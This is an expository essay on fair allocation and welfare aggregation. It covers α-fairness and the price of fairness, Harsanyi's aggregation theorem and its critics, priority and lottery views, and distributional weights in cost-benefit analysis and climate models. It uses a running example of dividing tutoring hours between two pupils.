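| α = 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Nash product | 6 | 6 |
| α = 2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Maximin | 9 | 4.5 |

Under the new scale, Ben gets more time if α is below 1, because he looks like a faster learner, and less time if α is above 1, because he looks better off. These effects cancel out at α = 1. Re-marking then multiplies the product of the gains by five for every split, so the best split doesn't change.

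The Nash product therefore needs no common unit, unlike the plain sum, but it also can't reflect that an hour may matter more to one pupil than to the other. In Sen's example, the disabled person's factor of one half doesn't affect the split, so the two people get £30,000 each, instead of £20,000 for the disabled person and £40,000 for the other. This removes the penalty for being disabled but doesn't compensate for the disability.

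The Nash product depends on where the scale starts. The example counted only points gained, so both pupils started at zero. If both start with a mark of 40 and the school multiplies their final marks, Ana gets all 12 hours, because they raise her mark by 36 points, or 90%, and would raise Ben's by only 12 points, or 30%. The starting point doesn't change how the plain sum divides the hours. A school that uses the Nash product, or any other positive and finite α, has to decide whether it cares about the points gained or the final marks.

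### How much of the total does fairness cost?

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the share of the largest possible total that is lost under a fair rule. Maximising the Nash product gives Ana and Ben a total of 24 points out of a possible 36, so the price of fairness is one third.

Bertsimas and colleagues use air traffic as their motivating case. When bad weather disrupts flights, the US aviation authority has to reassign take-off and landing slots. Researchers had proposed many ways to minimise the total cost of the delays, but the authority had adopted hardly any of them. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness, since the proposals might have left some airlines worse off than under existing practice.

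They then worked out how high the price could be. Their main result assumes that everyone could reach the same maximum if nobody else mattered. It also assumes that the set of achievable outcomes is bounded, includes its own edge and is convex. With n people, the price is then at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the Nash product
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin.

For two people these limits are 8.6% and 11.1%, and for five they are 30.6% and 44.4%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) lowered the 8.6% limit to 6.7%. With 100 people the formulas give 81% and 96%. These are worst-case limits, and the actual price of fairness may be far lower.

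An ordinary communications network can reach the limit. Suppose three links in a row can each carry one unit of traffic. Three short connections use one link each, and two long connections use all three. The largest possible total is 3, which gives each short connection a full unit and the long ones nothing, because a long connection takes up capacity on all three links to deliver one unit. Maximin gives all five connections a third of a unit, for a total of 5/3. That is 44.4% below the largest total, exactly the limit for five connections. The Nash product gives each short connection 0.6 and each long one 0.2, for a total of 2.2, which is 27% below the largest.

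In a 2012 paper, Bertsimas and colleagues extended the analysis to every α under the same assumptions. The fraction of the largest total achieved in the worst case shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)), which is one over the square root of n at α = 1 and approaches one over n as α grows. They suggest that a manager could use such curves to choose α before knowing the details of each case, so that competing parties don't reopen the question every time.

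The 8.6% limit for two people assumes equal maximums, but in the tutor example Ana could gain 36 points and Ben only 12, and the price of fairness is 33%. A second theorem in *The Price of Fairness* covers unequal maximums, and for these numbers its limit is 45% for the Nash product and 41% for maximin. However, the paper's version of maximin compares the fraction of their own maximum that each person reaches, which gives Ana 18 and Ben 6. A school that compares the points themselves will choose 9 and 9 and lose 50% of the maximum total, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

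Bertsimas and colleagues defend the assumption that everyone's maximum achievable welfare is equal because people often rescale welfare to make it comparable. Cao and colleagues accept this defence where the numbers only express each person's preferences, but not where they measure something specific, such as years of life after a transplant or minutes of delay. They also show that the share of total welfare lost by choosing a fair division is largest when one person could gain a great deal and everyone else very little. The low figures for small groups therefore don't apply to cases like Nozick's utility monster.

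The limit also depends on convexity. In the earlier case where both pupils learn slowly at first, an even split reduces the total from 36 points to 20. That is a loss of 44%, four times the limit for two people. Tossing a coin to decide who gets all 12 hours would restore convexity, because each pupil could then expect 18 points and the total would stay at 36. One pupil would still end up with nothing, so whether this is fair depends on whether equal chances are enough.

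The word "price" implies that the plain sum is the standard. Someone who cares most about the worst-off could instead measure how far the lowest level of welfare under each rule falls below the highest minimum possible. Bertsimas and colleagues also measured this loss in 2012 and called it the "price of efficiency". For Ben, that highest minimum is 9 points. He loses all of it under the plain sum, a third under the Nash product and about 15% under α = 2.

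### Sharing a network and a language model

Network engineers adopted these rules because many connections compete for the same links. *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP* defines maximin and proportional fairness for the rates at which connections send data. It adds a weighted version that is fair "per unit charge", so customers who pay more get more. Mo and Walrand studied the whole α family for networks in 2000, and engineers have since called such allocations "α-fair". The formula is the same as Atkinson's, with data rates in place of incomes.

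TCP, the protocol that controls how fast most internet connections send data, behaves roughly like a member of this family. According to *Fluid model for a network operating under a fair bandwidth-sharing policy*, TCP divides capacity approximately as α = 2 would if each connection were weighted by one over the square of its round-trip time, the time data takes to reach the other end and come back. If two connections meet the same congestion and one has twice the round-trip time, that one gets half the speed. TCP in effect gives distant users' traffic less weight, whether or not any engineer thought it mattered less.

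Companies that run large language models have to divide processor time among many users' requests. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a scheduler that counts the text it has processed for each client, weighting input and output separately. It takes the next request from the client with the lowest count. When a client returns after a quiet spell, the scheduler raises that client's count to the level of the others, so clients cannot build up priority while inactive.

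Users who receive equal amounts of text may not receive equal service. *Equinox* (2025) also counts waiting time for the user and processor use for the operator. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) study agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly to complete a task. They point out that systems built for speed can favour agents whose earlier text the server can reuse, at the expense of others. Their scheduler, Duru, measures how much longer each agent takes than it would alone, adjusts for how busy the system is and gives priority to those furthest behind. In their tests, Duru reduced this slowdown by an average of 44% at the 99th percentile, which is close to the worst case. Its total output ranged from 92% to 127% of that of the leading system they compared it with.

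*eFAIR* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies leximin to requests that share an hourly electricity budget. The result depends on the units, as it did for Ben. In the paper's example, three requests each receive 20 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Running alone, the first would get 100 and the others 50 each. All three are equally well served in raw speed, but the first is the worst served relative to what it could get alone, at 20% compared with 40% for the others. The operator can also give a request a higher "entitlement", which makes it count as worse served at the same speed. An entitlement of 1.5 lowers the third request's score from 0.40 to 0.27. In tests, the system raised the tenth-percentile score by 28% to 31% over the best alternative that kept within the budget.

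Some operators may prefer to put fairness in the constraints. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) maximises revenue and either limits the gap in processor use between classes of request or subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) has a fairness setting, α, that works in the opposite direction from Atkinson's, so a smaller value means stricter fairness and possibly less output.

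## Can the plain sum be justified?

Network engineers often try to move away from the largest total, but utilitarians regard it as the best result. For a long time, though, utilitarians offered little argument for adding benefits up. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing in particular, and very little in John Stuart Mill. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018), say that he sketched one version in a few lines of a 1953 paper and introduced another in a more detailed 1955 paper. Both versions start from choices with uncertain results.

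### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The 1955 argument uses gambles to measure how good each outcome is for one person. Suppose no time with the tutor counts as 0 for Ana and 12 hours count as 1. If 6 hours for certain are as good for her as a 70% chance of 12 hours and a 30% chance of none, 6 hours count as 0.7. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the theory in the 1940s. The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

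A ranking of gambles has such numbers if it meets four conditions. It must compare every pair of gambles. If gamble A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles must not change which is better, a condition called independence. And if A is better than B, and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be better than B, and some other mixture of them must be worse than B.

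Harsanyi's theorem, in the form that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain, has three premises:

- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person meets the four conditions.
- Society's ranking of gambles meets them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better for society. This is the Pareto principle applied to prospects instead of final results.

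It follows that society's ranking maximises a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with every weight above zero.

The proof turns on two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ana and Ben get 6 hours each | Neither gets any |
| Second toss | Only Ana gets 6 hours | Only Ben gets 6 hours |

Each pupil has an even chance of 6 hours in both tosses, so by the Pareto premise the tosses are equally good. If society's utility is zero when neither pupil gets anything, then half the value of helping both must equal half the value of helping only Ana plus half the value of helping only Ben. The value of helping both is therefore the sum of the values of helping each. When only Ana's hours vary, society has to rank gambles as she would, so its utility is hers multiplied by some fixed number, which is her weight.

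The proof combines any outcome for Ana with any outcome for Ben, including combinations the school can't afford. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless because a theory of what is better should cover merely possible cases.

That benefits add up is not one of the theorem's assumptions, which makes the theorem a serious challenge to anyone who prefers another formula. For example, the product of the two pupils' utilities is zero whenever one pupil gets nothing, so a school that maximised the expected product would rank the first toss above the second, although neither pupil has any reason to care which toss the school uses.

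### An equal chance of being anyone

In Harsanyi's other argument, a rational observer chooses for society with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in it. In the original tutor example, the observer has a 50% chance of living Ana's life, with her tastes and circumstances, and a 50% chance of living Ben's. If utility is proportional to points, the observer can expect an average of 18 points if Ana gets all 12 hours, 12 if the hours are split evenly, and 9 if each pupil gets 9 points. The observer therefore gives Ana all the hours, because with equal chances the option with the largest total also has the largest average.

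This offers a reply to Sen's case of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard. Someone equally likely to be either would choose the unequal incomes, because money does more good for the pleasure-wizard. It is hard to settle whether that choice justifies the incomes or discredits the observer. John Roemer found a similar result in 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a disability reduces how much someone benefits from money, the insurance that people would buy before knowing who they were taxes disabled people to benefit the rest. Nozick's utility monster is less troubling for the utilitarian. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that nobody can really imagine a life millions of times better than any human life, so our reaction to the case may be a poor guide.

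Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, but he did not let them use probabilities and argued that they would pick maximin. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that maximin is a poor rule for risky choices in general. It would make someone refuse a much better job in another city if taking it meant flying there, because the plane might crash. This objection is strong against maximin as a rule for everyday risks but weaker against Rawls's own use of it, since his choosers are settling the terms of a whole life and have no second chance.

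### What equal weights require

The aggregation theorem yields only a weighted sum. Its premises allow Ben's weight to be ten times Ana's, or a tenth of it.

Weights can also be hidden in the choice of units, since rescaling Ben's test marks has the same effect on the sum as changing his weight. The lack of visible weights in a formula is therefore not evidence that it counts people equally.

Equal weights require two further assumptions. The first is that levels of well-being are comparable between people. The second is impartiality, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state as the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Suppose Ben's weight is 2 and Ana's is 1. If Ana's level is 10 and Ben's is 4, the weighted sum is 18. Swapping their levels raises the sum to 24, which violates impartiality.

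The observer argument depends on comparing people just as much as the theorem does once one adds impartiality. The equal chances seem to produce equality directly, but the observer must still judge how good 12 hours would be in Ana's life compared with Ben's, and this judgement sets the exchange rate between them.

### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Ana's 6 hours had a utility of 0.7. That could mean that 6 hours do her 70% as much good as 12. It could also mean that they do her half as much good and she is right to be cautious about gambling with her education. We can't tell which from her ranking of gambles alone.

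Sen granted that the utilities help to predict choices under uncertainty, but saw no reason to take them as measures of welfare. In his view, Harsanyi had shown that social value is linear in a certain set of numbers, which falls short of utilitarianism. John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991). If we replace a person's utilities with other numbers in the same order, such as their squares when none are negative, the social formula is no longer a plain sum of those numbers. Using the numbers that make it a sum is a choice about how to represent the ranking.

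Suppose everybody's utility is the square root of their well-being. The sum of utilities then ranks outcomes in the same order as the formula with α = 0.5, which expresses the priority view. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links neutrality towards risk in well-being to the plain sum, and caution about that risk to extra weight for the worse off.

The plain sum of well-being requires the further assumption that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it offers more well-being on average. On that assumption, a coin toss that would either double all the good in a person's life or destroy it is no worse for them than keeping what they have. Few people would accept that about their own lives. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend the assumption indirectly. They argue that impartiality already forces everyone's utility to follow the same curve, and that a straight line is the only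 shape that favours neither caution nor boldness. That seems a weak reason, since caution might be correct.

Greaves offers a different defence of Harsanyi, arguing that before the 1940s the word "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale. There was a fact about which lives went better, but perhaps none about whether one improvement was exactly twice another. Similarly, whether one box is "twice the size" of another depends on whether size means height or volume. If so, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague idea precise, rather than mistaking one quantity for another, and he showed that the sum is right when well-being is defined his way.

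In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) address Sen's demand for an independent measure by imagining a classical utilitarian who already has welfare numbers for everyone and ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding them. They assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's premises. The ranking can then be represented by two sums, one of the welfare numbers and one of the utilities from gambles. Moving one unit of welfare from Ana to Ben leaves the first sum unchanged, so it must also leave the second unchanged, however much welfare the two pupils start with. This is possible only if a unit of welfare always adds the same amount to the second sum. The two measures therefore agree, and anybody else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of real welfare.

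A critic can still reject the assumption about gambles. If Ana and Ben are right to be cautious when gambling with their welfare, no ranking that adds up welfare can meet Harsanyi's premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen, not to have proved utilitarianism.

Neither reply helps the school much. Nobody derived exam points, or most other quantities that organisations maximise, from people's attitudes to gambles. The theorem gives a reason to add utilities derived from such attitudes, which few institutions measure. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* makes the related objection that Harsanyi's theory requires a very high and perhaps unattainable amount of information.

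### Diamond's coin

Suppose the school has one place on a summer course, and Ana and Ben would benefit equally from it, so that giving it to either is equally good. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond pointed out that if society ranks gambles by expected utility, tossing a coin for the place can be no better than handing it to Ana, because the expected total is the same. Yet the toss gives Ben a chance, and most people would call it fairer.

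Diamond's example counts against the second premise, that society's ranking should meet the conditions for expected utility, and specifically against the independence condition. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces a line of criticism to this example, which Sen extended in 1970. Harsanyi rejected the criticism and asked in the title of his 1975 reply whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", the standard of consistency he applied to individual choices.

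He had a point, because if a toss is better than giving Ana the place, then a second toss looks better than giving it to her even after she wins the first. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance, but then fairness depends on what has already happened, which a ranking of future outcomes alone leaves out.

Another response is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw is different from losing because nobody considered you, and if the second is worse for Ben, the sum can count that harm. John Broome takes the structure of Harsanyi's theorem to show that the social good is a sum of individual goods, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this still leaves room for considerable inequality aversion in measuring each person's good. However, building more fairness into what counts as a benefit makes the sum less informative, because adding up benefits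 then rules out less.

Broome raised a further puzzle. Suppose there were two places, and the coin decided whether both pupils got one or neither did. Each pupil would have the same even chance as in Diamond's toss, and they would end up equal whichever way the coin fell. Someone who cares about equality in the result will prefer this toss. But the two tosses have the same form as the pair in Harsanyi's proof, which are equally good under the Pareto premise. So a person who shares both this intuition and Diamond's rejects two of the three premises. According to the encyclopedia, it is hard to construct any criterion that ranks all the options as these intuitions suggest.

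### Gains to one person and losses to another

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". It makes sense to sit through an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. But when Ana gets all the tutor's time, Ben gets nothing in return for his loss. Rawls thought utilitarians had applied the way one person balances good and bad within a life to a whole society, as if society were one person.

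That describes the observer argument quite well, since the argument treats everybody's life as a possible future of a single chooser. It is less accurate about the aggregation theorem, which starts with separate people and requires only that society respect what is better for each of them.

The objection may also count against too many rules. Maximin takes from Ana to help Ben, and she receives nothing in return either. Any rule that goes beyond Pareto efficiency will sometimes impose a loss on one person for the sake of another. The objection then reduces to a demand that the loser be able to see the decision as reasonable. One reason we could give Ben is that his loss of 12 points allowed Ana to gain 36. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how badly off he is, which the plain sum does not take into account.

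### Priority without equality

Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?*, published in 1995, separated two reasons for helping Ben first: that Ben is worse off than Ana, and that he is badly off, whatever Ana's position. Parfit compared the second reason to the effect of altitude on people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down.

Valuing equality differs from giving priority to the worse off when a change makes people more equal but benefits nobody. Suppose Ana has 18 points and Ben has 9, and the school could take away half of Ana's, leaving them with 9 each. Somebody who values equality for its own sake must find something good in this, even if they think it worse overall. This is the levelling-down objection, and many people find it decisive. On the priority view, nothing about the change is good, because nobody gains. An egalitarian can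 accept the implication and reply that equality is one value among several. The disagreement is about the reasons for a ranking, so two people could rank every allocation the same way and still disagree about whether levelling down is good in any respect.

Sometimes the rankings differ too. A formula for three pupils might count the lowest level three times, the middle one twice and the highest once. Suppose the school must choose between 40 points for Ana with 20 for Ben, and 27 points each. If Cal has 0 points, 27 each scores higher, by 81 to 80. If Cal has 60, 40 and 20 scores higher, by 200 to 195. Cal's level is the same under both options, but it changes Ana's and Ben's places in the order, and so their weights. Under the priority view, Cal's level makes no difference to the choice.

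Economists call this independence from unaffected people separability, and Harsanyi used it in a third argument, which Marcus Fleming had first proved in 1952. The argument doesn't involve gambles, and it shows that if there are at least three people and some technical conditions hold, a separable ranking must order outcomes by a sum of numbers, one for each person. But those numbers may be a curved function of well-being, so the argument supports the priority view as much as the plain sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the remaining question is what to add up.

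### When priority conflicts with people's prospects

Suppose well-being has an independent scale, and a gamble is better for someone when its expected well-being is higher. Ben has an equal chance of ending up at 4 or 64. One option would raise the lower outcome from 4 to 9, and another would raise the higher outcome from 64 to 74. The second option is better for Ben because it raises his expected well-being by 5 points, compared with 2.5 for the first. But a planner who maximises the expected square root of well-being picks the first, because going from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the square root, while going from 64 to 74 adds only about 0.6. The planner therefore chooses the worse prospect for Ben, even though nobody else is affected.

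In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009), Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve use such conflicts to object to the priority view. In their example, someone has an equal chance of developing a very severe impairment or a slight one, and must choose a treatment before knowing which. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat less bad, and the other would remove the slight one. If the person could reasonably be indifferent between the treatments, so could a stranger choosing on their behalf. But if one person were certain to develop the very severe impairment and another the slight one, the stranger should help the person who would be worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the priority view can't explain this shift, since it gives extra weight to the worse condition in both cases. They attribute the shift to the separateness of persons, because two people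 have competing claims only in the second case.

A defender of priority could apply the extra weight to each person's expected well-being instead of to final results. Ben would then get the course that is better for him. The same formula would rank Diamond's toss above giving Ana the place. Many will welcome that ranking, but society's choices would no longer follow expected utility theory.

The Pareto premise also takes no account of inequality that is certain to happen. Suppose Ana and Ben could each have 10 points for sure, or toss a coin that leaves the winner with 22 and the loser with 0. The toss gives each of them 11 points on average, so the Pareto premise favours it. Yet the planner knows that one of them will end up with 22 and the other with 0, and someone who gives enough priority to the worse off would reject that result whoever won. Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued in 2013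 that a planner should choose as they would with full information, even though this sometimes means rejecting the option that gives each person better prospects.

The Pareto premise has another weakness when people disagree about the facts. Ana and Ben might each agree to the toss because each is convinced of winning. Following their preferences would then mean deferring to a mistake about the coin, and it is easier to defend deferring to people about their own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harsanyi's theorem becomes an impossibility result once people's probabilities can differ.

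### One dose, five people

Adding is more open to question when goods are indivisible. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek imagined a supply of a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin because, he argued, each person stands to lose only their own life and nobody suffers the loss of five lives.

A coin toss would save three people on average, whereas maximising the plain sum would save five. A lottery that picked one of the six with equal probability and saved everyone on that person's side would save 4.3 on average. These lower averages count against the lotteries only if one already thinks that lives add up, which Taurek denied.

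The number of people on each side can matter even if we don't add up their losses. Frances Kamm and others have argued that when we can save only one of two people, their claims balance and a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and we still toss a coin, that person's life has made no difference to what we do. On their view, letting the extra person tip the balance respects everyone's claim. This argument works well when the losses are equal, but it gives little guidance on whether many small losses can outweigh one large one. Under the plain sum, they always can if there are enough of them.

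Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) explains why lotteries seem right in some cases and not in others. He distinguishes claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving someone a good. He holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If the school had promised Ana 8 hours and Ben 4, it could divide its hours in that proportion. It can't split a place on a summer course, so if their claims are equal, giving the place to Ana satisfies her claim fully and Ben's not at all. A lottery gives each pupil an equal chance, which is a partial substitute for an equal share.

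Broome thinks fairness can be outweighed. Saving five people instead of one without holding a lottery may be unfair to the one, but still right because four more people survive. On this view, someone has to weigh efficiency against fairness, whereas the plain sum includes only efficiency.

### Claims, desert and rights in a formula

A function of final welfare levels can't express everything in this list. The welfare levels can be identical whether Ana got the course place by winning a draw or because the head likes her. Welfare figures alone also can't show whether anyone would prefer another person's share to their own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

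A formula can reflect more moral concerns if the description of an allocation includes more information. It can reward equal chances if the description includes each person's chances, and it can penalise departures from proportion if the description records what each person was promised. To account for desert, Roemer proposed taking the lowest level of well-being in each group of equally deserving people and then averaging these minimums across groups. Whoever decides which people are equally deserving still makes most of the moral judgement.

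Rights fit less well, because on Nozick's account they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Even with a large penalty for each violation, a planner could still violate one person's right in order to prevent two other violations, which Nozick meant to rule out. Rights can instead limit the set of permitted allocations, as the budget does. The planner then never trades them against benefits, but whoever defines the set has to decide which rights to include and what happens when two of them conflict.

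A head teacher who gives Ana all 12 hours can therefore defend her choice. She would have to hold that a point is worth the same in either pupil's life, however far behind one of them is, and that the larger gain outweighs any claim either pupil has to a share of the tutor's time. Thoughtful people accept both, and the plain sum is a defensible view about distribution. But it needs that defence as much as maximin or the priority view does, and the fact that 36 is the largest total doesn't justify it.

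## Who gains when benefit is measured in money?

A government deciding whether to build a road or restrict a pesticide usually carries out a cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on each effect and adds up the results. For things that nobody buys directly, such as a quiet street, economists use willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to have them. For someone who loses from the decision, they can use the smallest payment that would leave that person no worse off.

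Suppose a council could move a lorry route from one street to another. A household on the first street has an income of £60,000 a year and would pay £300 for the quiet. A household on the second street has £15,000 and would need £200 to put up with the noise. If the change affects nobody else and costs nothing to make, the benefits exceed the costs by £100 and the project passes a cost-benefit test.

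Income affects this result in two ways. People with more money can offer more for the same thing, so the £300 may reflect a larger bank balance rather than a greater dislike of lorries. The council also counts every pound equally, although an extra pound usually does less for someone who already has many. Manski discusses a review of criminal justice research in which Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael apply this point to policing. Wealthy residents can pay more for protection, so measuring benefit in money can lead analysts to recommend moving officers from a poor neighbourhood to a wealthy one. The two reviewers find this worrying but still want cost-benefit analysis to be a main input to policy, because of an argument about compensation.

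### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the argument around 1939. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they do. The lorry project passes because the richer household could pay the poorer one £250, which would leave each £50 better off.

Kaldor and Hicks wanted a less restrictive test than the Pareto principle. Waldmann uses free trade to illustrate the problem. A country on its own can produce 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth. If it opens its borders and specialises in wine, it can have 60 bottles and 50 bolts, but the cloth-makers have to take work as grape-pickers and end up with less of each. Opening the borders therefore fails the Pareto test. It passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because the extra goods would be enough to make everyone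 better off. Politicians still have to decide who gets them.

*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes Sen's description of such tests as "either redundant or unconvincing". If the winners do pay, we can judge the outcome with the payments included and don't need the test. If they don't pay, it is unclear why the change is an improvement for society. In the lorry case, the poorer household gains nothing if its neighbours could afford to compensate it but don't.

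The test can also give contradictory results when there is more than one good, which Waldmann credits Tibor Scitovsky with showing. Suppose that under one policy a vineyard owner has two bottles of wine and a weaver has one bolt of cloth, while under another the owner has one bottle and the weaver has two bolts. Each prefers one bottle and one bolt to two of their own good. After a switch to the second policy, the weaver could give the owner a bolt. The owner would then be better off than under the first policy and the weaver no worse off, so the switch passes. But after a switch back, the owner could give the weaver a bottle. The weaver would then be better off than under the second policy and the owner no worse off, so the switch back passes too.

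### Weighting a pound by income

Analysts who want to take income into account can multiply each household's gains and losses by a distributional weight:

weight = (reference income / household's income)^η

The reference income is usually the national median, the income of the household in the middle. The number η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when income rises by 1%. With a reference income of £30,000 and η = 1, the lorry project fails:

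| | Household on £60,000 | Household on £15,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | +300 | −200 | +100 |
| Weight | 0.5 | 2 | |
| Weighted | +150 | −400 | −250 |

When η is 1, weighting amounts to comparing each household's gain or loss as a share of its own income. The richer household gains 0.5% and the poorer one loses 1.3%.

Changing the reference income multiplies both weighted amounts by the same number, so it doesn't affect whether this project passes. It does matter if an analyst compares weighted benefits with an unweighted cost, such as a bill the Treasury pays.

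The project fails only because the poorer household gets too little compensation. If the richer household paid the poorer one £170, the weighted total would be +5, even though the poorer household would still be £30 worse off.

*Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, explains that distributional weights can make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare, whatever the recipient's income. Even a utilitarian who wants the plain sum of welfare, with no preference for equality, therefore needs unequal weights on money. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income and one household has four times the income of another, an unweighted total of pounds counts a unit of the richer household's welfare four times as much as a unit of the poorer household's. Someone who holds the priority view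 would give the poorer household's pounds an even larger weight than the utilitarian does.

### Where estimates of η come from

Freeman and Groom (2026) gather UK estimates in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for HM Treasury, the finance ministry. The last column below shows what each estimate would mean for the two households.

| Evidence | Estimate of η | Value of a pound to the poorer household, relative to the richer one |
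|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction at different incomes | 1.32 | 6.2 times |
| Tax rates at different incomes | 1.52 | 8.2 times |
| How national spending responds to interest rates | 1.58 | 9.0 times |
| How much insurance people buy | 2.19 | 20.8 times |

Each method relies on a strong assumption. Surveys of life satisfaction measure welfare most directly, but only if people use the answer scale in the same way. The tax-rate method assumes that the government wanted every taxpayer to make an equal sacrifice. The last two methods use people's choices about moving their own money between years or protecting themselves against bad luck. As with Harsanyi's gambles, those choices may not show how to compare one person's gain with another's loss.

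Groom and Maddison (2019) combined UK estimates of η into a single figure of about 1.5. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25, partly because they give less weight to evidence from private choices about risk and saving. They also consider expert opinion, including an earlier survey in which the median recommendation was 1 and the mean was 1.35. They call their figure a "deliberate social calibration", so it is partly a value judgement. They suggest checking candidate values with Okun's leaky bucket. At η = 1.25, taking a pound from someone with twice the recipient's income is worthwhile as long as no more than 58% of it is lost in the transfer.

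The exact value makes no difference to the lorry project, which passes only if η is below 0.29, but it can matter in closer cases. If the richer household gained £1,180 instead of £300, the project would pass at η = 1.25 and fail at 1.3.

### Negishi weights in climate models

Estimates based on foreign aid can be below 1. Some climate policy models go further and remove the effect of income differences between regions altogether.

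Integrated assessment models combine models of the economy and the climate. Many search for the path of emission cuts that maximises total welfare over time. Some treat the world as a single region, so they leave out inequality between countries. Others add up the welfare of several regions and assume that extra consumption does less good in richer ones. Maximising that sum would mean moving income from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes were equal.

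Modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. He proved that a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income. Stanton describes how modellers apply the idea:

1. They run the model with no trade or transfers between regions.
2. They calculate how much an extra dollar of consumption would add to utility in each region and period.
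3. They set each region's weight to the inverse of that number and run the model again with the weights fixed.

Suppose consumption per person is $40,000 in one region and $4,000 in another, and utility is logarithmic. An extra dollar adds ten times as much utility in the poorer region, but Negishi weights count utility in the richer region ten times as much, so moving a dollar between the regions leaves total weighted utility unchanged. In the tutor example with diminishing returns, every efficient split was the best under some set of weights. Negishi weights are the set under which the existing distribution of income is the best.

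The modellers whom Stanton quotes had practical reasons for using unequal weights. Yang and Nordhaus found in 2006 that equal weights in the RICE model made large amounts of capital flow out of the richest region through a channel meant for sharing technology. They regarded these flows as redistribution under a pretext. Keller and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve social welfare, but they thought that without unequal weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

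Stanton objects that most people who use the results have never heard of the weights. They see a policy described as optimal and don't know that this assumes welfare matters more in rich regions and that income can't be redistributed.

She also accuses the modellers of "trying to have it both ways", because they use diminishing marginal utility to justify spending less on future generations but ignore it when comparing regions today. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. With logarithmic utility, a dollar of climate damage to them then counts about a seventh as much as a dollar spent on cutting emissions today, before any discount for time itself. Yet in any one year, a dollar lost in a poor region counts no more than a dollar lost in a region ten times as rich.

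Stanton would accept several remedies. Modellers could keep the weights but explain their effect, or publish results with and without them. They could maximise income instead of welfare, which would at least treat regions and generations consistently. They could also use models that simulate policies without searching for the one with the highest welfare. A few models already give extra weight to poorer regions.

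The modellers have a real problem, because a carbon policy that depends on equalising the world's incomes is of little use to a negotiator. Stanton replies that aid and debt relief already redistribute income, and that the policies these models produce often require emission cuts that current technology can't achieve. But even if large transfers are impossible, modellers can rule them out in the constraints without also changing the welfare weights. The model would then still count a flood in a poor region as worse than a flood that cost a rich region the same amount.

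This could raise or lower the recommended carbon price, because poor regions would also feel the costs of cutting emissions more. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) notes that economists know carbon prices depend heavily on how a model discounts future welfare, but have done comparatively little research on regional weights.

### Leaving redistribution to the tax system

The main defence of unweighted totals is that governments can redistribute with less waste through taxes and benefits. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument about legal rules in 1994, and it carries over to public projects.

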